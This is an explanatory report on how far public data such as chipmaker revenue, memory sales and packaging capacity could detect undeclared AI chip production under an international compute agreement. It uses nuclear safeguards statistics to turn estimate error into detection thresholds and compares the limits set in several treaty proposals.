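# How much undeclared AI chip production could public data detect?

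## What is undeclared AI chip production, and what can outsiders see of it?

AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI systems. An international agreement that limits computing power for AI would need a count of how many of these chips exist and how many more are made each year. The simplest way to get that count is to require manufacturers to report it. Undeclared production consists of the chips they make but don't report.

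Suppose a chipmaker declares that it made one million AI chips last year, and an outsider with no right to enter the plant wants to know whether that figure is too low. The company's accounts show $30 billion of revenue from AI chips, and press reports put the price at about $25,000 each. That implies 1.2 million chips, 200,000 more than declared. The company may have hidden 200,000 chips, or the average buyer may have paid $30,000, in which case the declaration is correct. The outsider can't tell which from the accounts alone, so they have to look for other evidence (memory purchases, packaging capacity, orders for machines) and know how far wrong each kind can be.

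The case is hypothetical, because no agreement in force in late November 2026 appears to require a state or company to declare its AI chip output. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes the newest multilateral text, the San Francisco Declaration ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI). Its signatories say they will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and the article mentions no duty to report production. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen a few days later and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Stricter agreements have been drafted, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the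 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would have monitors track chips from the fabrication plant onward.

### From wafer to sale

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, sends its designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Google's orders reach TSMC through the chip firm Broadcom, and Amazon develops its chips with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. TSMC prints the processor dies onto silicon discs called logic wafers. It has the vast majority of world capacity for the two generations of manufacturing process that matter here, 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre.

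This first step is hard to detect because phones, PCs and networking equipment use the same kind of wafer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps open datasets on AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that the four leading US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. If they had secretly taken 10% more, total wafer output would have had to rise by about 1%, or other buyers, such as phone makers, would have received slightly fewer wafers. An outsider watching TSMC's totals would be unlikely to notice either change.

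Outsiders can learn more from memory. Each AI chip has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside its processor die, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Almost all of it goes into AI chips, and published specifications show how much each chip needs. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, and its older H200 has 141. An outsider who can estimate how much HBM the three companies sold, in dollars or gigabytes, can therefore roughly estimate the maximum number of chips of a given model that anyone could have built. Outsiders can sometimes spot unusual purchases too. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before US export controls closed that market.

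TSMC also handles the third step, packaging. Its CoWoS process, which today's leading AI chips depend on, joins the processor dies and memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The public evidence is mostly analysts' estimates of how many CoWoS wafers TSMC can process in a month. Multiplying that number by the packages that fit on a wafer gives the most packages TSMC could make, but actual output may be lower, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a line is running or idle. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four US designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. They still take roughly 80–85%, so a hidden customer would have to use the remainder or take some of what the four appear to be using.

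Testing comes next, to weed out the packages that don't work, and it leaves the least public evidence of any stage. Epoch AI has data series for logic, memory and packaging, but none for testing. An outsider who has estimated the number of packages must still guess how many failed, and a maker could hide working chips by recording them as scrap.

Most public estimates start from sales. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and the total for the nine months to October 2025 was $111.0 billion. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's commentary, and divides each part by an estimated price to estimate the number sold. It can then check the result against a rare direct statement from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. He said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and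 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding sales to China.

Other designers mostly disclose less. Google doesn't publish how many of its TPUs (its in-house AI chips) it buys, so the estimate starts from the AI revenue Broadcom reports. For Huawei, Epoch AI has no revenue model and combines outside analysts' volume estimates. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is an exception. Its annual report for 2025 gives the total number of units it produced and the number it sold, across all product lines. These totals are closer to the declaration in the invented case than anything Nvidia publishes.

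Outsiders can also look for undeclared chips among the buyers, who are few. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could count at the end of 2025. Undeclared chips sold to one of them would have to go into data centres whose size many people already try to estimate.

These traces appear at different times. Epoch AI assumes that a chip uses its logic wafer about 12 weeks before it is sold, and its packaging and memory about 8 weeks before, so many chips are half-made at any moment. Blackwell chips that were unfinished at the end of September 2025, for example, had already used wafers but not yet memory. An agreement would therefore have to define when a chip counts as made. Otherwise, a maker who counts finished packages and an outsider who counts wafers will get different totals even if both are honest, and the outsider's total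 will usually be higher when the industry is growing fast.

### Two ways to hide output

A maker can produce undeclared chips through diversion or on a hidden line. In diversion, the maker declares that a line exists but underreports how many chips it produces. A hidden line is a fabrication or packaging line that the maker has not declared, or has declared as making something else, such as phone processors.

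Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which adapts nuclear inspection methods to chips, uses slightly different categories. It distinguishes between under-reported output, undeclared machines inside a declared plant, and entire undeclared plants. Undeclared machines in a declared plant form a hidden line, as a secret factory does, but they are much harder to see from outside. Baker also uses "divert" to mean secretly removing finished chips from a data centre or warehouse, which is different from under-reporting production.

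With diversion, outsiders know where the plant is and have some idea of its capacity. The hidden chips need no new building or machines, and they draw on the same supply of wafers, packaging capacity and memory as the declared ones. The evidence is therefore that public data imply the makers used enough material for more chips than anyone has declared or can identify. This gap is called the residual.

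Unaccounted-for supply always has possible innocent explanations. Epoch AI's dataset has a row called "Other" for the supply of each component left over after subtracting the estimated share of the four US designers. Designers outside the dataset may have used that supply, some capacity may have stood idle, a supplier may have stored the parts, or the estimate for the four designers may be wrong. Diverted chips would fall in the same row, and the number alone could not distinguish them from these other causes. A maker under suspicion could also claim that its yield, the share of dies that work, was low that year.

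No estimate includes the capacity of a hidden production line, so the accounts for the known plants can balance while it runs. But the line needs clean rooms, electricity, trained staff and many machines, including, for the most advanced processes, extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Building and equipping it leaves physical and commercial evidence, much of it before the line produces its first chip. Outsiders can look for a building with no convincing purpose, or for machines that a supplier sold but whose location is unknown. Unless the owner also has a secret source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), they must buy it from the three known suppliers, and those purchases will be among the HBM sales that outsiders can't match to known buyers.

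Some schemes would combine the two. A cheat could have a declared fabrication plant print extra AI dies, record them as phone processors and send them to a secret packaging line. Because AI chips use a small share of leading-edge wafers, the extra dies would be hard to notice in the total. A packaging line is also smaller and easier to hide than a full fabrication plant. This looks like the hardest arrangement for outsiders to see, and the memory purchases may be the only part that shows up in public figures.

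Revenue data helps in either case only if someone sells the chips and records the sale honestly. A state that builds chips for its own programme doesn't have to sell them.

A smuggled chip differs from an undeclared one because its maker produced, counted and sold it openly before it reached a buyer who was not allowed to have it. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that in November 2026 Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, the third time that year he had authorised such action. Those chips are already included in Nvidia's revenue and in every estimate of world output, so comparing declared with estimated production would not find them. Even a perfect system for tracking sold chips would miss a chip that its maker never recorded.

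### What counts as public

Public data is information that anyone can obtain without inspection rights or secret intelligence, such as company filings, trade statistics, press reports, analysts' estimates and commercial satellite images. It excludes most of what arms control specialists would use first. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists several methods that depend on access, including chip identifiers, logs of each chip's activity, and inspections of chip plants, which could establish how many chips a plant makes and of what kind. To catch under-reporting, Baker suggests attaching instruments to the chip-making machines and permanently monitoring the factory gates. To find undeclared plants, Baker suggests using national satellites, monitoring suppliers' sales, and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. Only the satellites and the monitoring of suppliers'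 sales have public counterparts, and both are more useful for detecting hidden production lines than diversion.

Information from people who work in the plants is only sometimes public. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and they list chip production among the claims these methods could verify. Confidential interviews with inspectors don't produce public data, but an employee might also talk to a newspaper. A single leak of that kind could be more useful than several years of revenue estimates, though outsiders can't count on getting one.

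Much of the public data is also not independent, because it comes from the companies that would be making the declarations. Nvidia reports its own revenue, so an analyst's estimate of unit sales based on that revenue isn't independent evidence. Figures from TSMC, the memory makers and the large buyers are more independent, since a company hiding production would need their silence or help.

### How much the world makes

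AI chips differ so much in computing power that a count of chips alone would mislead. Capacity is therefore usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPU v7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e, while one million H20s, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, equal only about 150,000. A producer that declared the number of chips but not the models could therefore hide a great deal of capacity. H100e figures are based on rated specifications, and real performance can differ.

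By this measure, the designers that Epoch AI tracks had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI assumes about 16 million were already running. The launch post for the same dataset, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, had given a total of more than 15 million, so any such figure needs a date. Most of the 20 million was sold in 2025. The medians in the quarterly table that Epoch AI generated in January 2026 add up to about 5 million H100e from the start of 2022 through September 2024, which leaves about 15 million for the next fifteen months. If the last quarter of 2024 accounted for about 2 million, sales in 2025 came to about 13 million. This estimate is rough because the subtraction mixes two editions of the data, but it puts 2025 sales well above 10 million.

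The pace was still rising at the end of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia in the fourth quarter, 976,000 for Google, and smaller amounts for AMD, Amazon and Huawei, for a total of about 4.5 million.

All these figures are estimates of sales, and for most of them the top of Epoch AI's range is about twice the bottom. Undeclared production equal to a tenth of a year's output of 13 million H100e would be 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025.

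## How much hidden production would matter?

The amount of hidden production that outsiders need to detect, whether 1.3 million H100e or a hundredth of that, depends on what someone could do with the chips. Suppose public data would reveal any hidden production above 500,000 H100e. That would be enough if the danger starts at a million, but not if it starts at 50,000. An agreement's goal quantity is the smallest undeclared quantity it needs to detect. Nuclear inspectors have an official figure of this kind for bomb material, but governments have never agreed on one for AI chips.

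One way to estimate how much hidden production would matter is to calculate how many chips a cheat would need to train a model on the scale of the largest known ones.

### The chips behind one training run

Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. Researchers measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, and the number of chips needed follows from a simple division:

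chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × training time)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, it would complete about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A cheat would need about 145,000 H100s to repeat the run in that time. That is 1.1% of the roughly 13 million H100e sold in 2025, or 1.4% if actual sales were nearer 10 million.

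Older models needed far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 6,000 H100s running for 100 days. It estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, or about 18,500 H100s over the same period. But developers often publish too little for a direct calculation, and Epoch AI then infers the size of the training run from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose training it knew more about, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, GPT-4.5 could have needed as few as about 8,000 H100s or as many as about 41,000.

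Finding a newer model for the formula is difficult. In September 2026, more than a year after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest run that Epoch AI could name. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest run of mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would need about 720,000 H100s, or 5.6% of 2025 output. No published measurement of a particular model supports this extrapolation.

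The goal quantity also may not need to rise with the size of the largest run. A cheat needs more chips each year to keep up with the leading companies, but not to train a model as capable as Grok 4. If such a model was dangerous in 2025, it doesn't become safe because someone else has trained a larger one.

### Slower runs and better algorithms

The calculation assumes a 100-day training run. Companies hurry because they have competitors and customers, but a secret project might accept a slower run. In a full year, 40,000 H100s could do the work that 145,000 would do in 100 days. Lower-precision arithmetic would also reduce the number of chips needed. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a secret project that could train entirely in 8-bit at 50% utilisation would need only about 58,000 chips for the 100-day run.

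Algorithms have a larger effect over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, relies on an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. If so, the number of H100s needed to match Grok 4 would fall as follows:

| Length of run | Algorithms of mid-2025 | One year later | Two years later |
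|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 145,000 | 48,000 | 16,000 |
| One year | 40,000 | 13,000 | 4,400 |

The last of these figures is about 0.03% of 2025 output. Patience and two years of progress would thus reduce the goal quantity more than thirtyfold.

The threefold rate is a historical average, and progress can come in jumps. According to the research behind it, a single invention, the transformer (the network design used in today's language models), produced a 7.2-fold saving. But a cheat benefits only from improvements they know about, and the draft treaty would ban much of the research that produces them.

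Grok 4 may show how much algorithms matter. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements its rivals had made. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, though it labels the estimate speculative. That is about 43,000 H100s running for 100 days, less than a third of the figure for Grok 4.

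These numbers may be too low because they cover only a single successful training run. AI companies also use a lot of computing power on experiments to find out which training methods work. A secret project would need more chips or more time to run its own experiments, though it could skip many of them by copying a published method.

### The limits in proposed agreements

Another approach is to start from the limits suggested by treaty drafters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four mainly describe verification methods. The other four set numerical limits: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025); a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues to build a "pause button" for AI by controlling computing power; and the Machine Intelligence Research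 Institute's draft.

The table gives the largest training run each would allow, and the number of H100s that could reach that size in 100 days at 40% utilisation. The last column converts limits on a cluster's speed into numbers of H100s.

| Proposal | Largest permitted run (operations) | H100s to reach it in 100 days | Limits on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10²⁴ | 290 | Monitoring above 16 |
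| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | Licence above 100, ban above 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | Licence above 1,000, ban above 100,000 |

The limits on runs, and the goal quantities they imply, differ by a factor of a thousand. Limits on runs and limits on clusters can also imply different goal quantities within one proposal. *A Narrow Path* allows at most 10,000 H100s in one cluster, but that many chips would take almost eight years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. Enforcing the cluster limit would require looking for about 10,000 hidden chips, while looking for 290,000 might be enough to enforce only the limit on runs.

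The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is the strictest and most detailed. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². The ban would start at 10²³ for further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. States would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 system exceeds the limit. The draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which five B300 chips would exceed.

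The drafters chose 16 partly by working out what a cluster of that size could do. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, it would reach the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the prohibited size. They also considered how hard clusters are to find. They expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The number 16 is therefore a compromise between danger, feasibility and wanting to leave hobbyists alone, and the drafters describe their figures as best guesses.

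For production, the same draft allows no missing chips. Monitors would follow every new AI chip until someone installed it in a declared facility, and a plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Even broken chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body had arranged to certify their destruction. Under a looser version meant only to prevent a 10²⁴ run within 100 days, monitors would need to detect about 290 missing H100s, or one in every 45,000 sold in 2025.

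Proposals without numerical limits sometimes imply a goal quantity through their scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for 100 days would complete about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly less than training GPT-4 took. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could work together on a large training run, so monitors may have to watch fairly small data centres. Twenty-nine such sites would have the 145,000 chips needed for a run the size of Grok 4's, if the connections between them didn't slow the work too much.

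Any of these limits could change after an agreement took effect. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower its limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would let the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without further approval. If a limit were lowered, a monitoring system that could barely detect the original goal quantity might no longer be adequate.

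### Stopping development or keeping a balance

The proposals with the lowest limits aim to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. For that purpose, the number of hidden chips matters, rather than their share of the world total, because a hidden cluster can train the same model whether the rest of the world has 20 million chips or 200 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this point when it answers the objection that new chips will soon vastly outnumber any old ones left unmonitored.

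Other agreements might aim to stop one rival from gaining an advantage over another. Baker and colleagues note that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. A state with this worry cares about the ratio of its computing power to its rival's.

The same hidden stock can be alarming for the first aim and almost irrelevant for the second. Under a halt, the owner of 145,000 hidden H100e could repeat Grok 4's training run every 100 days and, on paper, pass the 10²⁴ limit in about five hours. But if two rivals have 10 million H100e each and one hides 145,000 more, its lead is only 1.45%, and it's hard to see what it could do with that.

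If the rivals could tolerate a 10% shift in the ratio, the goal quantity would be a million H100e, about seven times the hidden stock. That quantity depends on the cheating state's declared stock. For a state that has declared 2 million H100e, a 10% shift takes only 200,000, and a hidden stock of 145,000 would increase its computing power by 7%. An agreement meant to keep a balance would therefore require closer monitoring of the weaker side's production, where each hidden chip shifts the ratio more.

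Chips smuggled into China, though their makers had declared them as sales, show how a quantity that is small worldwide can be large for one country. An April 2026 report by Isabel Juniewicz, summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025. That is about 3% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by then, but about a third of China's total.

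The amount of hidden production that would matter also changes over time, rising for the goal of keeping a balance and falling for the goal of protecting a halt. If both rivals doubled their stocks to 20 million H100e in a year, a 10% shift would take 2 million. Over the same year, a threefold improvement in algorithms would reduce the stock needed to match Grok 4 from 145,000 to 48,000. Production estimates accurate to within a fixed percentage could therefore remain adequate for keeping a balance while becoming steadily worse at protecting a halt.

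Comparing total stocks makes sense only if both sides may use their declared chips as they like. If inspectors stop anyone from using declared chips for large training runs, the cheat has 145,000 chips available for such a run and the honest rival has none, so the advantage is far larger than 1.45%. An agreement that restricts how states use their chips would therefore need a low goal quantity even if its purpose were to keep a balance.

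Either aim depends on the total hidden stock, which can build up over several years. A maker who hid 48,000 H100e a year, less than 0.4% of 2025 output, would have enough for the Grok 4 run after three years. Some of the stock might also predate the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million existing chips may have no traceable owner (by "chips" they probably mean H100e, since their world total of 20.2 million matches Epoch AI's count in that unit). They also conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. A state that already had 100,000 hidden would need only 45,000 more to repeat the run in 100 days.

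## How does an error bar become a detection threshold?

Whether outsiders could detect those 45,000 chips, or the full 145,000, depends on how large the errors in their estimates usually are when nobody is cheating. Nuclear inspectors use a statistical test to convert measurement error into the smallest loss they can expect to detect, and the same test works for chips.

### Setting the alarm

The invented chipmaker declared one million chips, and an outsider estimated that it made 1.2 million, which leaves a residual of 200,000. If the declaration is honest, the whole residual is error in the outsider's estimate, and it could just as easily have been negative.

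To judge whether 200,000 is a lot, the outsider needs to know how large such errors usually are. Statisticians measure this with the standard deviation, written σ (sigma). Suppose σ is 100,000 chips and the errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. If no production were undeclared, about two-thirds of residuals would lie between −100,000 and +100,000, and only about 2% would exceed +200,000.

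The outsider then chooses an alarm level, above which a residual counts as suspicious. An honest maker's residual could exceed any level by chance, and the probability of this is the false-alarm rate, α (alpha). To keep α at 5%, the outsider needs a level that 95% of honest makers' residuals stay below. The normal quantile, z, is that level measured in standard deviations above the average. For 95%, z is 1.645, so the alarm level is 164,500 chips, and a residual of 200,000 would set off the alarm.

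Now suppose the maker really is hiding chips. On average, each hidden chip adds one to the residual, so the whole bell curve moves up. If the maker hides exactly 164,500 chips, the curve is centred on the alarm level and the outsider catches the maker half the time. To catch them 95% of the time, the curve has to move up by another 1.645σ, so that only 5% of it remains below the alarm level. That 5% is the chance of a miss, β (beta), and 1 − β is the detection probability. In general:

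detection threshold = (z for 1 − α + z for 1 − β) × σ

With a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% detection rate, the threshold is 3.29σ, or 329,000 chips. Hiding 100,000 chips would still set off the alarm 26% of the time, and hiding 200,000 would do so 64% of the time.

When a declaration arrives, the outsider compares the residual with the alarm level. The parties to an agreement use the detection threshold, which is twice the alarm level here, to judge in advance how much a cheat would have to hide before the outsider could be expected to notice.

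### Reading the threshold off an interval

Analysts who estimate chip output usually publish a range instead of σ. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval extends 1.645σ on either side of the best guess, so its full width is 3.29σ, the same as the detection threshold. An outsider who accepts a 5% false alarm rate can therefore reliably detect undeclared production only if it is at least as large as the interval's full width, and has an even chance of detecting half that much.

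The alarm goes off when the declared number is below the bottom of the interval. In the invented case, the interval runs from about 1,035,000 to 1,365,000 chips, so the declaration of one million is just low enough to trigger the alarm.

The rule doesn't depend on the exact shape of the bell curve. The alarm level has to allow for overestimates, to protect honest makers, and a detectable excess also has to allow for underestimates, which would hide part of it. These two allowances add up to the width of the interval even if they are unequal, provided that 5% of errors fall beyond each end.

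Estimates of chip output usually come from multiplying and dividing uncertain quantities, such as revenue and price, so they are more likely to be wrong by some factor than by a fixed number of chips. It is therefore natural to describe the interval by the ratio of its top to its bottom, k. If the best guess is √k times the bottom of the interval and the top is √k times the best guess, the alarm goes off when the estimate is more than √k times the declaration. Reliable detection requires true output to be another √k times higher, or k times the declaration.

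If a maker declares one million chips and the interval has k = 1.5, the alarm goes off at an estimate of 1.22 million. The outsider would notice half the time if the maker truly made 1.22 million, and 95% of the time only if it made 1.5 million, 50% more than it declared. With k = 2, which is typical of Epoch AI's ranges, the alarm level is 1.41 million, and the outsider would have a 95% chance of noticing only if the maker made two million chips, one million of them undeclared.

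| Top of interval ÷ bottom (k) | Estimate that sets off the alarm (declaration = 100) | Hidden share of true output caught half the time | Hidden share caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 105 | 5% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 122 | 18% | 33% |
| 2 | 141 | 29% | 50% |

The rule can also be used to calculate the accuracy needed to detect a given goal quantity. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs 145,000 H100e. To reliably detect that amount hidden beside a declared output of 13 million, an outsider would need an interval whose top was only 1.1% above its bottom.

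### Where the rule comes from

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that states don't remove material for weapons. Where the material comes in sealed items, such as fuel assemblies, inspectors can count them. But a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, handles plutonium as liquid and powder. Its operators have to measure what goes in, what comes out and what remains, and then do this sum, usually once a year:

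material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a nonzero result is normal in such a plant because no measurement is exact. Inspectors combine the errors of the four terms into a σ for the whole sum and check whether measurement error alone could explain the result. Material unaccounted for is the nuclear equivalent of the residual, but the operator calculates it from measurements taken inside the plant, while an outsider has to infer chip output from a distance.

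The agency's goal quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms, which it calls a significant quantity. It defines this as the approximate amount from which making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out.

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how much plutonium could go missing undetected from Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005) recounts the calculation in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* The detection threshold is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories, multiplied by the relative measurement error and by 3.29. With an error of 1% and one inventory a year, the threshold is 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities.

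The figure implies that about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium pass through each year, so σ is about 75 kilograms and the alarm level about 123. Taking 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. To detect that amount reliably, the plant would have to measure its plutonium about thirty times more accurately. A measured shortfall of 123 kilograms would set off the alarm, and an actual loss of 246 kilograms would do so 95% of the time. Lyman confuses these two levels when writing that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kilograms before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened.

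Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) give the same result in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* and note that the agency still expected a 1% error in 2001. The two papers share an author, so their agreement is weak confirmation. But the 1% comes from the agency itself, and the rest of the calculation is multiplication. The agency's 2022 glossary still lists 1% for plutonium reprocessing, among values that date from the 1970s.

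More frequent inventories would help, because less plutonium passes through the plant between them. Rokkasho would process about 144 kilograms in a week, and 3.29% of that is less than 5 kilograms. Miller found that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden removal of a significant quantity. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that an inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave the plant no time to operate.

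An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, tested the accounts on a real loss. A broken pipe, discovered in 2005, had leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities. Lyman reports that nobody noticed the growing loss for eight months. The first warning then came from the plant's material accounts, because several of its safety indicators weren't working.

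Physicists describe the sensitivity of new instruments in the same terms. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) proposes monitoring a reactor through the antineutrinos it emits, which pass easily through its walls. The method could detect the loss of 73 kilograms of plutonium in 90 days, with a 95% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, but that is nine times the amount the agency aims to detect. *SNIF* (2010) applies a version of the test to undeclared reactors, which are a closer analogy to hidden chip lines. It sets an alarm level from the false-alarm rate, then finds the weakest signal that would exceed that level with the desired probability. This gives either the smallest reactor detectable at a known distance or the greatest distance at which a reactor of known power could be detected.

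When the agency couldn't meet its detection goal, it for a time judged plants by a relaxed standard, based on what their instruments could detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that this lowered the standard to fit the equipment. By 1991 the agency had dropped the relaxed standard from its criteria. Lyman suspects that this helped to hide how poor the accounting was, though some people saw it as a move towards stricter accounting. The drafters of a chip agreement could be similarly tempted to set a goal quantity based on what public data can detect, rather than on what a cheat could do with that many chips.

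### Choosing the error rates

The threshold depends on the chosen false-alarm rate and detection probability, here 5% and 95%. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the IAEA's outside advisers recommended a detection probability of at least 90–95% with a false-alarm rate below 5%. The IAEA's glossary gives a stricter 1% as an example of a typical false-alarm rate. The table shows the threshold as a multiple of the width of a 90% interval, assuming normally distributed errors.

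| False-alarm rate | 50% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.71 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

If outsiders tested ten honest chipmakers every quarter, a 5% false positive rate would produce about two false alarms a year, and a 1% rate about one every two and a half years. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them or switch off the equipment. Lyman argues for more tolerance of false alarms, pointing out that most people have accepted them at airports for the sake of security since the attacks of September 2001. He thinks plutonium deserves at least as much caution.

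Lyman's argument is stronger when an alarm leads only to further questions. If alarms led straight to sanctions, even one false alarm every few years might destroy an agreement. But where false alarms are tolerable, raising their rate from 5% to 20% still lowers the threshold for 95% detection by only about a quarter, while quadrupling the number of honest makers under suspicion.

### Errors that don't average out

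The IAEA's glossary distinguishes random from systematic measurement error. Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so averaging many measurements reduces it. Systematic error stays the same throughout a series, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it.

In the invented case, if buyers actually paid $30,000 per chip instead of the assumed $25,000, every quarterly estimate would be 20% too high. Averaging four quarters would halve σ, and therefore the threshold, if the errors were random. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that is the same every quarter, and the agreement between the estimates may even make the outsider more confident in them.

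Systematic error also changes what a 5% false-alarm rate means. With random error, an honest maker sets off the alarm about once in twenty tests. If all the error is systematic, there is a 5% chance that the method is wrong by enough to flag the same honest maker in every test. The method could also be wrong in the other direction and miss the same cheat year after year.

Some systematic errors come from differences in definition, such as counting wafers instead of sales. If output doubles every year, the 12-week delay between the two makes an outsider's total about 17% higher than the maker's. With an interval of k = 1.5, this difference alone would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 36%. An outsider who knows the delay can correct for it, but the accuracy of the correction depends on how well they know the growth rate.

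Nuclear plants show how such errors accumulate. In January 2003 Japan admitted that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than the fuel it received was estimated to contain. The gap was nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. Japan later attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 to radioactive decay, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Lyman questions how anyone could know these amounts so precisely. If the explanations are right, though, all three causes lowered the measured total, so the gap could only grow.

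At a nearby fuel plant, powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 about 69 kilograms were unaccounted for. The operator could measure the powder in place, but only with an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kilograms, so it couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It spent $100 million to remove and clean the old equipment and install new equipment, and reported in 1996 that the unaccounted-for amount had fallen below 10 kilograms.

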